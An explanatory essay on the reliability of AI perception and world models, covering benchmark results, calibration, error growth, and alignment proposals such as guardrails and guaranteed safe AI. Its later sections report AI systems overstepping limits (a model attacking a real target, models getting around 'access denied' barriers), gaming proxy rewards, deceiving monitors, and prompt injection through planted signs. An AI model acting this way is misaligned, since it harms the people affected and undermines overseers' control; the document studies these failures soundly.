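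It is difficult for a robot to tell whether it has seen one object twice or two similar objects. Suppose it sees a white cup on a table, walks around the room and sees a white cup again. This may be the same cup from behind or a second one, and the images may look the same in either case. To tell which, the robot has to keep track of where it has walked and where each cup is relative to that path. Tracking errors have more time to build up on a longer walk.

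Many benchmarks wouldn't reveal this weakness. Thompson sorted questions by the minimum a system must do to answer them, and found that well-known tests for robots mostly require only picking out one relevant image, as in "What color is the sofa?" "How many different cups did you pass?" is harder because the system has to carry information from one image to the next, which Thompson calls propagation. If a test had 90 easy questions and 10 hard ones, a model that got 90 percent of the easy ones and 10 percent of the hard ones would score 82 percent overall, despite keeping almost no running account of its surroundings.

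Thompson then built a benchmark from three recordings of journeys around a campus, each several hours long. A leading model did well on questions that needed only selection but very badly on those that needed propagation. It did much better on the propagation questions when it built an explicit, map-like memory step by step and searched that memory for the answer. The model could therefore interpret the individual images and use a record of them, but couldn't reliably maintain such a record internally. BAGEL's drawings of changing objects probably helped for the same reason.

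Both results weaken the claim that prediction alone has given these models a lasting internal picture of their surroundings. But they don't specifically support LeCun's proposal, since a memory made of text and images brought a large improvement without a predictor of abstract states.

### Does a system have to act in order to understand?

GPT-6.2 Astra's results count against the strongest version of the view that action is essential, that a system without a body from the start can't learn to act sensibly in the world. A model trained largely on text and images can direct a robot through many household tasks. But the results don't show that prediction is enough, because developers also train such models by reinforcement learning on tasks like programming, in which the model acts and receives feedback. The controllers that move a robot's arms and legs also learn from demonstrations of movement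 or practice in a simulator. Current evidence best fits a mixed account, in which models get much of the knowledge needed to choose actions from prediction and the skill needed to carry them out from data about actions. V-JEPA 2, which used a small share of robot data, also fits this account.

A 1963 experiment with kittens suggests a way to separate these contributions. Richard Held and Alan Hein connected pairs of kittens to a carousel so that one kitten walked around and pulled the other along in a basket. Both saw much the same things, but only the kittens that walked learned to use their sight normally, for example to put out their paws when approaching a surface. The passive kittens caught up soon after the researchers let them move freely.

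Researchers could do something similar with three networks of the same design, each already trained on the same text and video. The first would control a robot and choose actions whose results it couldn't yet predict. The second would learn from the robot's recordings, including its actions, but would start with different settings, so the first network would not have chosen those actions to correct the second's errors. The third would receive only the video. All three would then get the same brief training with the same controller and face situations absent from the recordings, such as a much heavier cup or a slippery table. The researchers would ask each network to describe in words what a push would do, generate a video of the result and then choose the right push for a given goal.

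If the network that saw only video did as well as the other two, learning to predict from video would be enough, at least for these tasks. If it did worse than the two networks with action records, and those two did equally well, LeCun would be right that a model needs to learn what actions do, but the model could learn this from someone else's actions. If the network that chose its own actions did best, that would be the best evidence that understanding has to begin with acting.

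## What these gaps do to reliability

When a model misreads a picture, it usually describes it as fluently as if it had read it correctly, then reasons from the mistake. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) tested eleven open models on pictures that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They counted only the pictures for which each model favored the expected answer without seeing the image. When shown the image, the models still favored that answer in 18 to 36 percent of cases. A user who asked about the pirate's bird might be told "a parrot", and nothing in the wording would show that the answer contradicted the picture.

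Models are less likely to follow the picture when the image is poor. When Vankadaru and DuTell heavily blurred pictures at the size the model receives, the share of answers that followed the picture fell by 20 to 48 percentage points.

### A misread gauge

Suppose an AI agent supervises the filling of a tank. A camera shows it a pressure gauge, and it has to close the valve at 8 bar. It reads the starting pressure correctly but then misses the needle's movement:

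| Minute | Actual pressure | Agent's reading | Agent's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 bar | 6.0 bar | Start filling |
| 1 | 6.8 bar | 6.0 bar | Open the valve further, since the pressure isn't rising |
| 2 | 7.9 bar | 6.0 bar | Suspect a weak pump and raise its speed |
| 3 | 9.3 bar | 6.0 bar | Continue filling |

Every decision would be sensible if the pressure really were 6.0 bar, and the agent would log a coherent account of a weak pump. If the camera had failed instead, the software would have received an error and could have closed the valve.

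This case is invented, but models do make the underlying error. For *Lost in Motion* (2026), Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues filmed three instruments while a machine moved their indicators at known speeds. In one test with a dial, all four models read the starting value correctly. Gemini 3 Pro then detected no movement, and only GPT-5.4 Thinking tracked the needle. Other readings stayed flat and then jumped, as if the model had used only a few snapshots. To pass, a model needed an average error of no more than 5 percent and readings that closely followed the true ones. Only GPT-5.4 Thinking passed, and only on one instrument. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

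Wrong readings can also look trustworthy because the rest of the answer is right. In *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025), the best of 18 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the correct unit for 96 percent of real instruments but a fully correct reading for only 30 percent. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, answered "10:10" for 73 percent of the clock photographs, which is about the time watches in advertisements usually show.

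### Invented findings and invented sentences

Medical images allow a direct comparison with experts. On the 50 difficult cases in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), radiologists diagnosed 83 percent correctly, trainees 45 percent and the best model, GPT-5, 30 percent. Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51 percent in Google's web interface and averaged 57 percent over three runs with more reasoning.

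The second version of the test has 200 cases and also scores confidence. A fully confident answer earns full points if it is correct and loses the same number if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum score is 2,000. A model that was always fully confident and right 60 percent of the time would score 400, while one that answered only half the cases, all correctly and with full confidence, would score 1,000.

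The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that radiologists scored 988.7 and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists. Much of the gap in scores therefore comes from confident mistakes, and several models would have done much better if they had more often declined to answer.

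Results on more ordinary images are mixed. In *Comparison of Multimodal Large Language Models and Oral and Maxillofacial Radiologists* (Çapar, Hasırcı and colleagues, 2026), two specialists detected about 90 percent of unexpected findings on dental X-rays, while three chat models detected 75 to 83 percent. For high-risk findings, the models detected 63 to 78 percent and the specialists more than 90 percent. However, *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* reports that AI reached board level by interpreting the images directly. Exam candidates know there is something to find, whereas radiologists at work also have to notice things nobody has asked about.

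The best-known evidence in speech recognition comes from Whisper, an OpenAI transcription model that is still widely used. In 2024 Allison Koenecke and colleagues used it to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on aphasia, a language disorder. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) recounts that about 1 percent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and that 38 percent of these inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence. Inventions were more common for people who paused longer, as people with aphasia often do.

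Transcription is less reliable when the audio contains no speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier study in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3 percent of such clips, often a subtitle phrase or a repeated acknowledgment.

Several repairs have since reduced the problem. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) cut invented words on non-speech audio by over 80 percent without making speech recognition worse. Aparin, Popov and colleagues lowered the rate from 87 to 27 percent on a different set of clips by altering the model's internal representations (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, 2026). Neither result shows how often a repaired model invents words during pauses in real conversation, which is what matters for a patient with aphasia.

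Agents that operate software from screenshots depend on reading text in images. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) found that models often answered worse when the same text came as a picture instead of typed characters, mainly because they were much less likely to reason step by step about a picture. This is only indirect evidence about agents, which also have to find the right button and notice whether a click worked.

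### Confidence and accuracy

These errors would do less harm if a model's confidence fell when it was likely to be wrong. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80 percent of the time when it states 80 percent confidence. A common measure sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the mismatch:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, and N is the total. In an extreme case from *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an average confidence of 0.999 but an accuracy of 0.556 on 2,000 questions about images, so its calibration error was about 0.44. Researchers calculated this confidence from the token probabilities of short answers, which may have inflated it.

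Calibration on text varies widely. Two leading models did better than the human tester in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a set of multiple-choice questions. But in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), where agents answered questions from documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98 percent confidence and was right about 82 percent of the time. Across models from six companies, 72 percent of the wrong answers came with a stated confidence of 80 percent or more.

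Good calibration on one kind of input doesn't guarantee it on another. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) found that vision-language models were badly calibrated on questions without images, even when their accuracy remained fairly high.

*Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which eight open models judged whether brain scans showed a tumor or another gross abnormality, and rated their confidence. A hospital might accept answers above some confidence threshold and send the other scans to a doctor. But on scans from patients treated for brain tumors, no threshold kept the error rate among accepted answers to 5 percent or less for any model, even when the researchers chose the threshold afterwards. When an error rate of up to 10 percent was allowed, one model could handle about a quarter of the scans, and the others at most 2.5 percent.

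That model, Gemma-4-12B, had an average confidence of 0.97 when it reported an abnormality and 0.905 when it reported none, in both cases whether or not it was right. Its confidence reflected which answer it gave more than whether the answer was correct. Rescaling can't fix this, because lowering every score leaves the scans in the same order. MedGemma-4B, a model trained for medicine, missed more than half of the abnormal scans, yet its stated confidence averaged 0.95.

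Yang, Han and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence depends on its description of the image in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026). They replaced the model's written description with a different one and measured how much its confidence changed. Confidence hardly changed in about 40 percent of comparisons for Qwen3-VL-4B, and in 82 to 90 percent for a version trained to be better calibrated. When the researchers hid the model's reasoning completely, its confidence rose. Such a model can learn how often it is right on a type of question without learning to recognize its mistakes.

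A model may contain information about its errors that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) found that the internal probabilities of two small models predicted their errors better than their stated confidence did. Users of closed models usually can't see these probabilities.

### Solving a task once or every time

People can also judge reliability by asking the same question several times. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro three attempts at each task in VIALS-AA, which uses scientific images. The two models solved about the same number of tasks at least once, but Astra was much more consistent. Of the tasks each model solved at least once, Astra solved roughly 84 percent on all three attempts and Kimi roughly 60 percent.

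If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, a model that solved 75 percent of tasks at least once in three attempts would have a 37 percent chance of success on each attempt and would solve only 5 percent of tasks all three times. Astra solved 63 percent all three times and Kimi 45 percent, so both models must succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. Repeating each task can therefore show which ones a model solves only some of the time.

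Agreement between repeated answers is also a useful measure of confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning usually made token probabilities less well calibrated, but made agreement better calibrated in all 16 comparisons. However, agreement can't reveal an error the model makes every time. When Fu and colleagues ran one gauge test ten times with Gemini 3 Flash, the model failed every time.

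### How small errors grow

Even when errors are rare, a long task is likely to contain at least one. If each step has a 99 percent chance of being correct and errors are independent, the chance that all 100 steps of a task are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. A minute of generated video at 24 frames a second has 1,440 frames. If each frame had a one in 1,000 chance of an object changing when it shouldn't, only 24 percent of one-minute scenes would be free of such changes. To raise that to 95 percent, the chance per frame would have to fall to about one in 28,000. Real errors often cluster, so these figures show the scale of the problem but don't predict how any particular system will perform.

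Errors in position can grow even when nothing goes obviously wrong. Suppose each prediction adds an error ε, and the scene multiplies the existing error by a:

e_{t+1} = a × e_t + ε

With a new error of 1 millimeter at each step, always in the same direction, the total is:

| Multiplier a | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 mm | 10 mm |
| 1 | 10 mm | 100 mm |
| 1.05 | 12.6 mm | 2.6 m |

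A marble settling at the bottom of a bowl has a multiplier below 1, because it ends up in the same place wherever it starts. Colliding billiard balls have a multiplier above 1, because a tiny difference in where they touch changes the direction they move afterward. A generated world could therefore be accurate enough for planning how to put a marble in a bowl but not for planning how to play billiards.

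A robot can limit this growth by taking a new picture after each action, as V-JEPA 2's arm did, to replace its prediction with an observation. Inside a generated world, the next frame is another prediction. Rerunning the simulation doesn't help either if the generator always gets gravity wrong, because every run will contain the same mistake.

Planning also tends to pick out a model's errors. Suppose a planner tries 1,000 ways to move a full cup, and only 10 would avoid a spill. If the generated world wrongly shows no spill for 2 percent of the other 990, about 20 bad plans will look successful along with the 10 good ones. A planner that chooses at random among these 30 will spill the cup about two times in three, even though the model predicts the outcome correctly for about 98 percent of the plans. The more plans it searches, the more chances it has to find such errors, as the agent did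 in the simulated version of Doom. Planning in a generated world is therefore safest over short stretches, with a check against the real scene before any action that would be hard to undo.

### Which remedies work

There is good evidence that tools for cropping and measuring help models with still images. Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, gave Google DeepMind's own figures for its robotics model. It read 86 percent of instruments correctly, and 93 percent when it could zoom in, mark points and calculate the reading with code. The tools halved the errors, but a robot that read 50 gauges on each round would still get three or four wrong. The previous version read 23 percent correctly, so most of the improvement came from the model rather than the tools.

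Cropping an image helps when a detail is too small, but not necessarily when the model's expectations override the picture. In Vankadaru and DuTell's experiments, cropping to the unexpected object made seven of nine open models less likely to answer according to the picture and clearly helped none. Sharpening the object didn't help either. Strengthening the parts of the network that carry visual evidence to the answer corrected at most a third of the errors.

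Comparing a model's answers with and without the images, as Asadi and colleagues did, is a good way to test a system before anyone relies on it, but it can't show whether a particular answer came from the image. Ordinary software can catch a failed upload by checking whether an image arrived, which is cheaper and more reliable than relying on the model to detect it.

Training can reward a model for getting visual details right, but the benefits don't always carry over. In *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?*, training on artificial gauges helped considerably with other artificial gauges but less with photographs of real ones. *VL-Calibration* (2026) rewards a model for judging separately how well it has seen and how well it has reasoned. When Yang and colleagues tested this training, it improved the overall match between confidence and accuracy but made confidence less sensitive to the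 description of the image. Rewarding a model for pointing to the part of the image that supports its answer would let people check where it looked, but the model could still point to the right needle and misread it.

A second sensor helps if it fails for different reasons. If the camera reading is wrong 7 percent of the time, an electronic pressure sensor is wrong 1 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 0.07 percent of checks. An agent that stopped whenever they disagreed would stop in about 8 percent of checks, which may be acceptable for a tank but not for a fast production line.

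Adding another modality to the same model gives less protection. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 2.5 scored 96.5 percent with sound, video and text intact, and 92.8 percent when researchers corrupted the video. When they corrupted both video and text, it scored 37.2 percent, so the intact sound was a poor substitute. A second model isn't a dependable check either. On the abnormal brain scans, on average only 3.6 of the eight models answered correctly, so a majority vote would often have been wrong.

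Abstaining works only if the system can tell which cases to leave to someone else. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at this in the second radiology test. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) found that a hospital needs its own labeled cases to certify a limit on errors, because methods trained on everyday images transferred poorly to medical ones. Those cases need to include patients as well as healthy volunteers. In the brain-scan study, InternVL2.5-8B met the 5 percent target on healthy people without deferring any scans, largely because it seldom reported abnormalities, but it missed more than half of the abnormalities in patients.

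### Uses that the evidence supports

The best-supported medical use is drafting reports for an expert who also examines the image. In an evaluation with over 20,000 CT and chest X-ray images, doctors made significantly fewer major errors when they drafted reports with a system from the company Aidoc (Yesil, 2026, *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors*). The evidence doesn't extend to people who can't check the draft. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that better-written explanations led readers of chest images to accept more of a model's suggestions, both correct and wrong, though expertise gave some protection.

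Doctors may become less able to catch a model's mistakes as they use it more. The Decoder cites a Polish study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. When they later worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22.4 percent of examinations, down from 28.4 percent before. The study was observational, so AI may not have caused the whole decline, but hospitals that rely on doctors to catch a model's mistakes have reason to keep testing how well those doctors work without AI.

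Automatic transcripts are good enough for searching recordings and preparing notes if someone keeps the audio and checks any passage that will affect a patient's treatment. Robots are useful for collecting readings from stationary gauges if a wrong reading leads only to a second check. The evidence doesn't yet support letting a general-purpose model follow a moving needle and control the valve by itself. For the tank, the model could keep the log and report anything unusual, while an ordinary pressure switch closes the valve at 8 bar.

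## What perception and world models change for alignment

An agent that reads a tank's pressure gauge perfectly may still overfill the tank if it prioritizes finishing early over the operator's limit. An aligned system has to understand what people mean and what its actions will do, and then act accordingly. Better perception and prediction help it understand but don't ensure that it acts accordingly. They can also make a badly aligned agent more dangerous, because it can use its knowledge of what the operator checks to predict what the operator will miss.

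Models can fail the second requirement while largely meeting the first. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute replayed the incident in simulation with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. As evidence mounted that the target was a real person, the model more often called an attack harmful when asked, but it attacked just as often. Anthropic also reports that, according to its analyses of the model's internals, Mythos 5 is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them.

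This doesn't necessarily mean the model wants to do harm. A driver can recite the safe following distance in an exam and still drive too close when late for work. Similarly, training that works for direct questions may carry over poorly to long, difficult tasks. In either case, a better understanding of the situation would not have been enough to stop the attack.

Training aimed at behavior does seem to help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a model runs into a barrier while working on a task, such as a message denying it access. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19 percent. Sol presumably understood "access denied", so most of the improvement probably came from how Astra responds to such a message. The barriers were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI warns that a model's awareness of being tested limits what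 the company's alignment tests can show.

### Why shared concepts might help

Understanding could still make the second requirement easier to meet. If a model forms the concepts people use, a few examples may be enough to teach it what "don't break anything" covers. People could also look for the concept of breakage inside the network and check whether a plan activates it. Anthropic's finding about Mythos 5 is a small success of this kind, because researchers could detect something like the idea of a transgression, even though the idea didn't restrain the model.

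The alignment researcher John Wentworth has given a reason to expect shared concepts, known as the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay that argues against the hypothesis, summarizes it as the claim that some compact summaries of the world are so useful for prediction that a wide variety of minds and machines will converge on them. A ceramic cup contains roughly 10²⁵ atoms, but almost nothing elsewhere in the room depends on what each atom is doing. What matters at a distance is where the cup is, how heavy it is and whether it leaks. If X is the complete state of the cup, Y is something further away and F(X) is a short summary, then F is a good abstraction when

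p(Y | X) ≈ p(Y | F(X))

for most choices of Y. A system that tracks the summary predicts nearly as well as one that tracks every atom, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

*Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of Wentworth's work, separates this claim from a second one about the mathematical form of the summaries. The second claim is that a natural abstraction is information that many parts of a system carry redundantly. For example, almost any patch of a cup's surface shows the cup's color, so the color is still visible when one patch is covered. Extra modalities should make such information more redundant. A network that hears and sees can detect that a cup broke from either the crash or the sight of the pieces, so it has two ways to learn the same concept. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis makes a similar prediction about trained networks, and the evidence so far supports agreement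 on broad categories more than on fine distinctions.

The hypothesis is better supported for cups than for values. Wentworth thinks the things people care about are very likely natural abstractions, but he is less certain that human values themselves are. *What is the natural abstractions hypothesis*, an explanatory article, adds that several natural abstractions might correspond to a single human one. "Harm", for instance, could correspond to injury, to distress or to the loss of something a person was entitled to keep. These usually occur together in stories and videos, so a model could learn only one of them, any one, and still behave well for a long time.

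Concepts may also depend on the observer. A cup's smell, which people barely notice, matters a lot to a dog. A system that perceives and predicts far better than people might find better summaries of the world than human concepts, much as physicists replaced classical mechanics with quantum mechanics. Its concepts would then become harder for people to recognize as it improved.

### What human-like representations have achieved

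In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether human-like representations have practical benefits. They illustrate the idea with a 16th-century alchemist who watches a modern chemist demonstrate a reaction. Both know the materials well, but the alchemist would learn little because he sorts them in ways unrelated to how they react.

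In their theory, a teacher describes a new object to a student by answering questions such as "Is it closer to a cup than to a lampshade?" If the student's representations differ from the teacher's, some answers are wrong from the student's point of view. With a share ε of wrong answers, each answer carries at most

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information. When 10 percent are wrong, C is 0.53 and the student needs nearly twice as many answers as a perfectly matched one. When 30 percent are wrong, it needs over eight times as many, and when half are wrong, no number is enough. But if 90 percent are wrong, the student can reverse every answer and is back to needing twice as many. Sucholutsky and Griffiths therefore predicted that both very human-like and very unlike models would learn quickly from few examples, while those in the middle would do worst.

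They compared 491 image classifiers with over 425,000 human judgments of similarity and found this pattern. It also appeared on pictures unlike the training photographs. This table gives the average accuracy of the five models most like people, the five closest to the average and the five least like people, by one of three measures of likeness:

| Test | Most human-like | Average | Least human-like |
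|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that usually fool classifiers | 60% | 10% | 31% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 62% | 39% | 51% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48% | 27% | 38% |

The differences are large, but each group has only five models, which may also differ in size and training. Across all 491 models, after correcting for ordinary accuracy, a model's distance from average likeness explained only about 2 to 6 percent of the variation in performance on photographs that fool classifiers, and about 20 percent for learning from one example per category. The link was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs used to measure likeness. The U-shaped result also matches the theory less closely than it appears to. The theory's worst case is a model that agrees with people half the time, but the experiment's middle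 group consisted of models with average likeness, whatever that average was.

Later work has strengthened the causal claim. Muttenthaler and colleagues changed models' representations to fit human judgments, and learning from single examples improved in most of their tests. In 2023, Andrea Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths turned from objects to values. They had language models judge how similar various actions were, then tested how well a learning system could predict people's moral ratings of actions from those similarities. Systems with more human-like similarities learned the ratings better and chose fewer bad actions while learning. This result is more relevant to alignment, but the system received people's ratings as its reward, so it is still an open question what happens when the reward is something else.

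### Small mismatches under strong optimization

Two concepts can agree in almost every ordinary situation and still lead to different behavior when an agent searches hard for the best score. Suppose a cleaning robot should leave no broken cups, but its concept is closer to "no visible broken cups". The two differ in perhaps one ordinary room in a thousand, where the pieces happen to lie under something, so they would match 99.9 percent of the time in a test on random rooms. But sweeping up takes five minutes and dropping a cloth over the pieces takes five seconds, so a robot that minimizes effort may choose the cloth every time, even though hidden pieces are rare in ordinary rooms.

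Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured this effect for language models in 2022. They treated one large scoring model as the true standard, trained smaller models to imitate its judgments, and then selected answers that the imitations scored highly. The true score of the selected answers closely followed

R = d (α − β d)

where d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally produce, and α and β depend on the imitation. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, as an illustration, choosing the best of about 150 answers gives the largest true improvement, 1.0. Choosing the best of 22,000 gives only 0.75, although the imitation's own score keeps rising. Larger imitations put off the decline. Better concepts should help in the same way, by allowing more optimization before a mismatch begins to dominate.

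Tests on everyday objects also leave out most of what people disagree about. Two neighbors can sort cups, jugs and fire engines identically but disagree about whether it is acceptable to read each other's letters. Understanding trust doesn't make someone trustworthy, since a con artist needs to understand it better than an honest person does. Convergence may even help a model deceive, because a network that easily forms a concept of what a user wants can also easily form concepts of a monitor and what it checks for.

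### Proposals that put the world model in charge of safety

LeCun draws a different lesson from such failures. He thinks a system's limits should be part of how it chooses actions, instead of habits that it picks up in training. His objective-driven systems would plan as a JEPA does, but with extra terms in the cost:

choose a_1, …, a_H to minimize C(ẑ_H) + Σ_t Σ_k λ_k G_k(ẑ_t)

C measures how far the predicted end state is from the goal, each G_k is a guardrail that penalizes a kind of unwanted state along the way, and λ_k is its weight. Suppose a robot carrying hot coffee can take a direct path that brushes past a person, with a score of 10, or a detour with a score of 14, where lower is better. A guardrail adds 100 to the direct path's score for passing too close, so the robot takes the detour. A user can't change that choice with a clever request, because users don't set the guardrails.

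But if the encoder has dropped the person from the representation ẑ, the guardrail has no effect and the robot takes the direct path. This has already happened to JEPAs on a smaller scale. Some encoders discarded the objects that the robot's tool was pushing, and the higher levels of H-JEPA tended to lose a dot that moved unpredictably, as a child in a kitchen is likely to do. Someone also has to write or train the guardrails, and Singh's results showed that a poor measure of distance can mislead a planner even when its predictions are good. Current JEPAs could support a guardrail that limits the speed of an arm, which requires little perception, but there is no evidence that they could support one like "don't frighten anyone".

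David Dalrymple and colleagues want more than a penalty built into the system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a guaranteed safe system by three components: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or a sound upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

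The proof applies to the model, so its value in the world depends on how far the two differ. If δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the world assign to any event, then

P(harm in the world) ≤ P(harm in the model) + δ

Over a long task, δ can be as large as the error per step times the number of steps. Even if the model predicts no harm at all, the error per step has to stay below one in a million to guarantee a risk below one in 1,000 over 1,000 steps this way. Learned models of everyday scenes are far less accurate than that, as Cosmos 3's videos of balls, ramps and pendulums showed.

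But the world model doesn't have to be complete. Dalrymple and colleagues allow it to be deliberately pessimistic and only as detailed as the specification requires. Suppose that the pressure in the tank must never exceed 8.5 bar, the pump can raise it by at most 1.5 bar a minute, the valve closes within 10 seconds, and a switch accurate to 0.1 bar triggers at 8 bar. The pressure then can't exceed 8 + 0.1 + 0.25 = 8.35 bar, even if an AI agent misreads the gauge. The guarantee fails only if one of the assumptions is false, for example because the valve sticks, and an engineer can test the assumptions. Such guarantees are feasible for machines whose physics people can write down. For a household robot or an agent on the internet, nobody has a world model that covers the relevant harms, and a specification of "harm" that a verifier can use is just as hard to write.

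Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, would rather not give the most capable systems goals at all. With colleagues he proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but doesn't act. It would help researchers, and it could also serve as a guardrail that estimates the danger of another agent's proposed action before the agent carries it out. To avoid overconfidence, it would keep several theories T in play and weigh them by how well they fit the data:

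P(harm | action, data) = Σ_T P(T | data) × P(harm | T, action)

In the earlier example, two lamps may be wired in series or in parallel. If a surgeon is working under one and an agent proposes to unscrew the other's bulb, the surgeon's lamp will go out only if the wiring is in series. When the recordings fit both circuits equally well, the estimated probability of harm is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and the guardrail stops the agent. If the model included only parallel wiring, the estimate would be 0 and the agent could go ahead.

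This proposal requires less of the world model than a proof does, because the model only needs to be uncertain where it might be wrong. But current models are poorly calibrated. A guardrail as overconfident as GPT-5.6 Sol was in the test with documents would approve many dangerous actions. Even an accurate guardrail would raise many false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose 10 of every million actions are harmful, and a guardrail catches 99 percent of those while wrongly stopping 1 percent of the rest. It would stop about 1,000 harmless actions for every harmful one, and people might soon switch it off.

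It is also unclear how long a predictor stays free of goals in practice. Anyone who repeatedly uses it to find the action most likely to achieve a goal, and then takes that action, has built an agent around it.

### Do refusals carry over to images and speech?

Developers mostly use text to train models to refuse harmful requests. A model that has learned to refuse a typed request may not refuse the same request when part of it is a picture, because the encoder may represent the picture differently from the equivalent words. Models also tend to reason less about text in images, which could weaken refusals that depend on reasoning about the request.

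The gap was visible in 2025. According to *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Raises Safety Concerns in AI Testing*, Google's own automated tests showed that Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than its predecessor at keeping to safety policies, by 4.1 percent on text prompts and 9.6 percent on prompts with an image. Both models are now old. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones for *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL*, with ordinary benchmarks and with prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. These are the safety scores of four models that take both text and images:

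| Model | Text, ordinary | Text, adversarial | With images, ordinary | With images, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 54% | 92% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 41% | 83% | 75% |
| Qwen3-VL | 80% | 33% | 83% | 79% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 46% | 68% | 68% |

On the ordinary benchmarks, each model's text and image scores are within six points of each other, which is consistent with safety training carrying over fairly well. The adversarial tests used different attacks for text and images, so the models' higher apparent safety on images may reflect the attacks more than the models. To measure transfer properly, researchers would have to present the same requests as typed text, pictures and speech, and compare the refusals request by request.

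OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on harmful requests that combined text and images, without the additional safeguards around the product. GPT-6 Astra generally did better, but it did slightly worse on hateful content, by a margin that could be due to chance.

Models that generate pictures did much worse in the study by Ma and colleagues. Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 60 percent on ordinary tests and 54 percent on adversarial ones, and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 scored 48 percent and 20 percent. Developers therefore don't rely on the generator alone. For OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, one set of classifiers screens requests before they reach the generator, and a separate multimodal model checks the inputs and the finished picture before the user sees it. A product like this can be reasonably safe even if its generator has learned to refuse few requests, but anyone who runs a similar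 generator without the checks loses that protection.

Speech leaves less time for such checks. A text system can hold back an answer until another model has read all of it, but a voice model that has to reply within a fraction of a second may already have spoken half a sentence when a monitor flags it. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes voice models, released in July, that listen and talk at the same time. Monitors follow the conversation and can steer a reply, interrupt it or end the call.

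OpenAI tested these models on prompts it had written from its safety policies and converted into speech, and on difficult cases from real users. They did as well as or better than the previous voice models on all the artificial prompts. On the real cases, GPT-Live-1's score for handling emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82, which was not statistically significant. OpenAI takes the first result as a sign that safety training transfers to speech for clear-cut risks, but cautions that real conversations are longer and more ambiguous. However, it compared new voice models with old ones, not speech with text. For the real cases, it transcribed the recordings before generating replies, and it is unclear from the card whether the models received the sound or only the transcript. If they received only the transcript, the test provides little evidence about how they respond to tone of voice.

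### Instructions hidden in what an agent sees

An agent that reads web pages, screens or street scenes will encounter instructions that don't come from its user. Attackers can plant such instructions to take control of the agent, which security researchers call prompt injection. Better perception doesn't solve this problem and may make the agent more vulnerable, since small print can mislead a model only if the model can read it. The agent needs to judge who wrote an instruction and what authority they have. A delivery robot should obey a sign that closes a corridor for cleaning but ignore a poster that tells robots to leave their parcels beside it. Both are writing on a wall, and a person tells them apart by knowing how buildings and their staff work.

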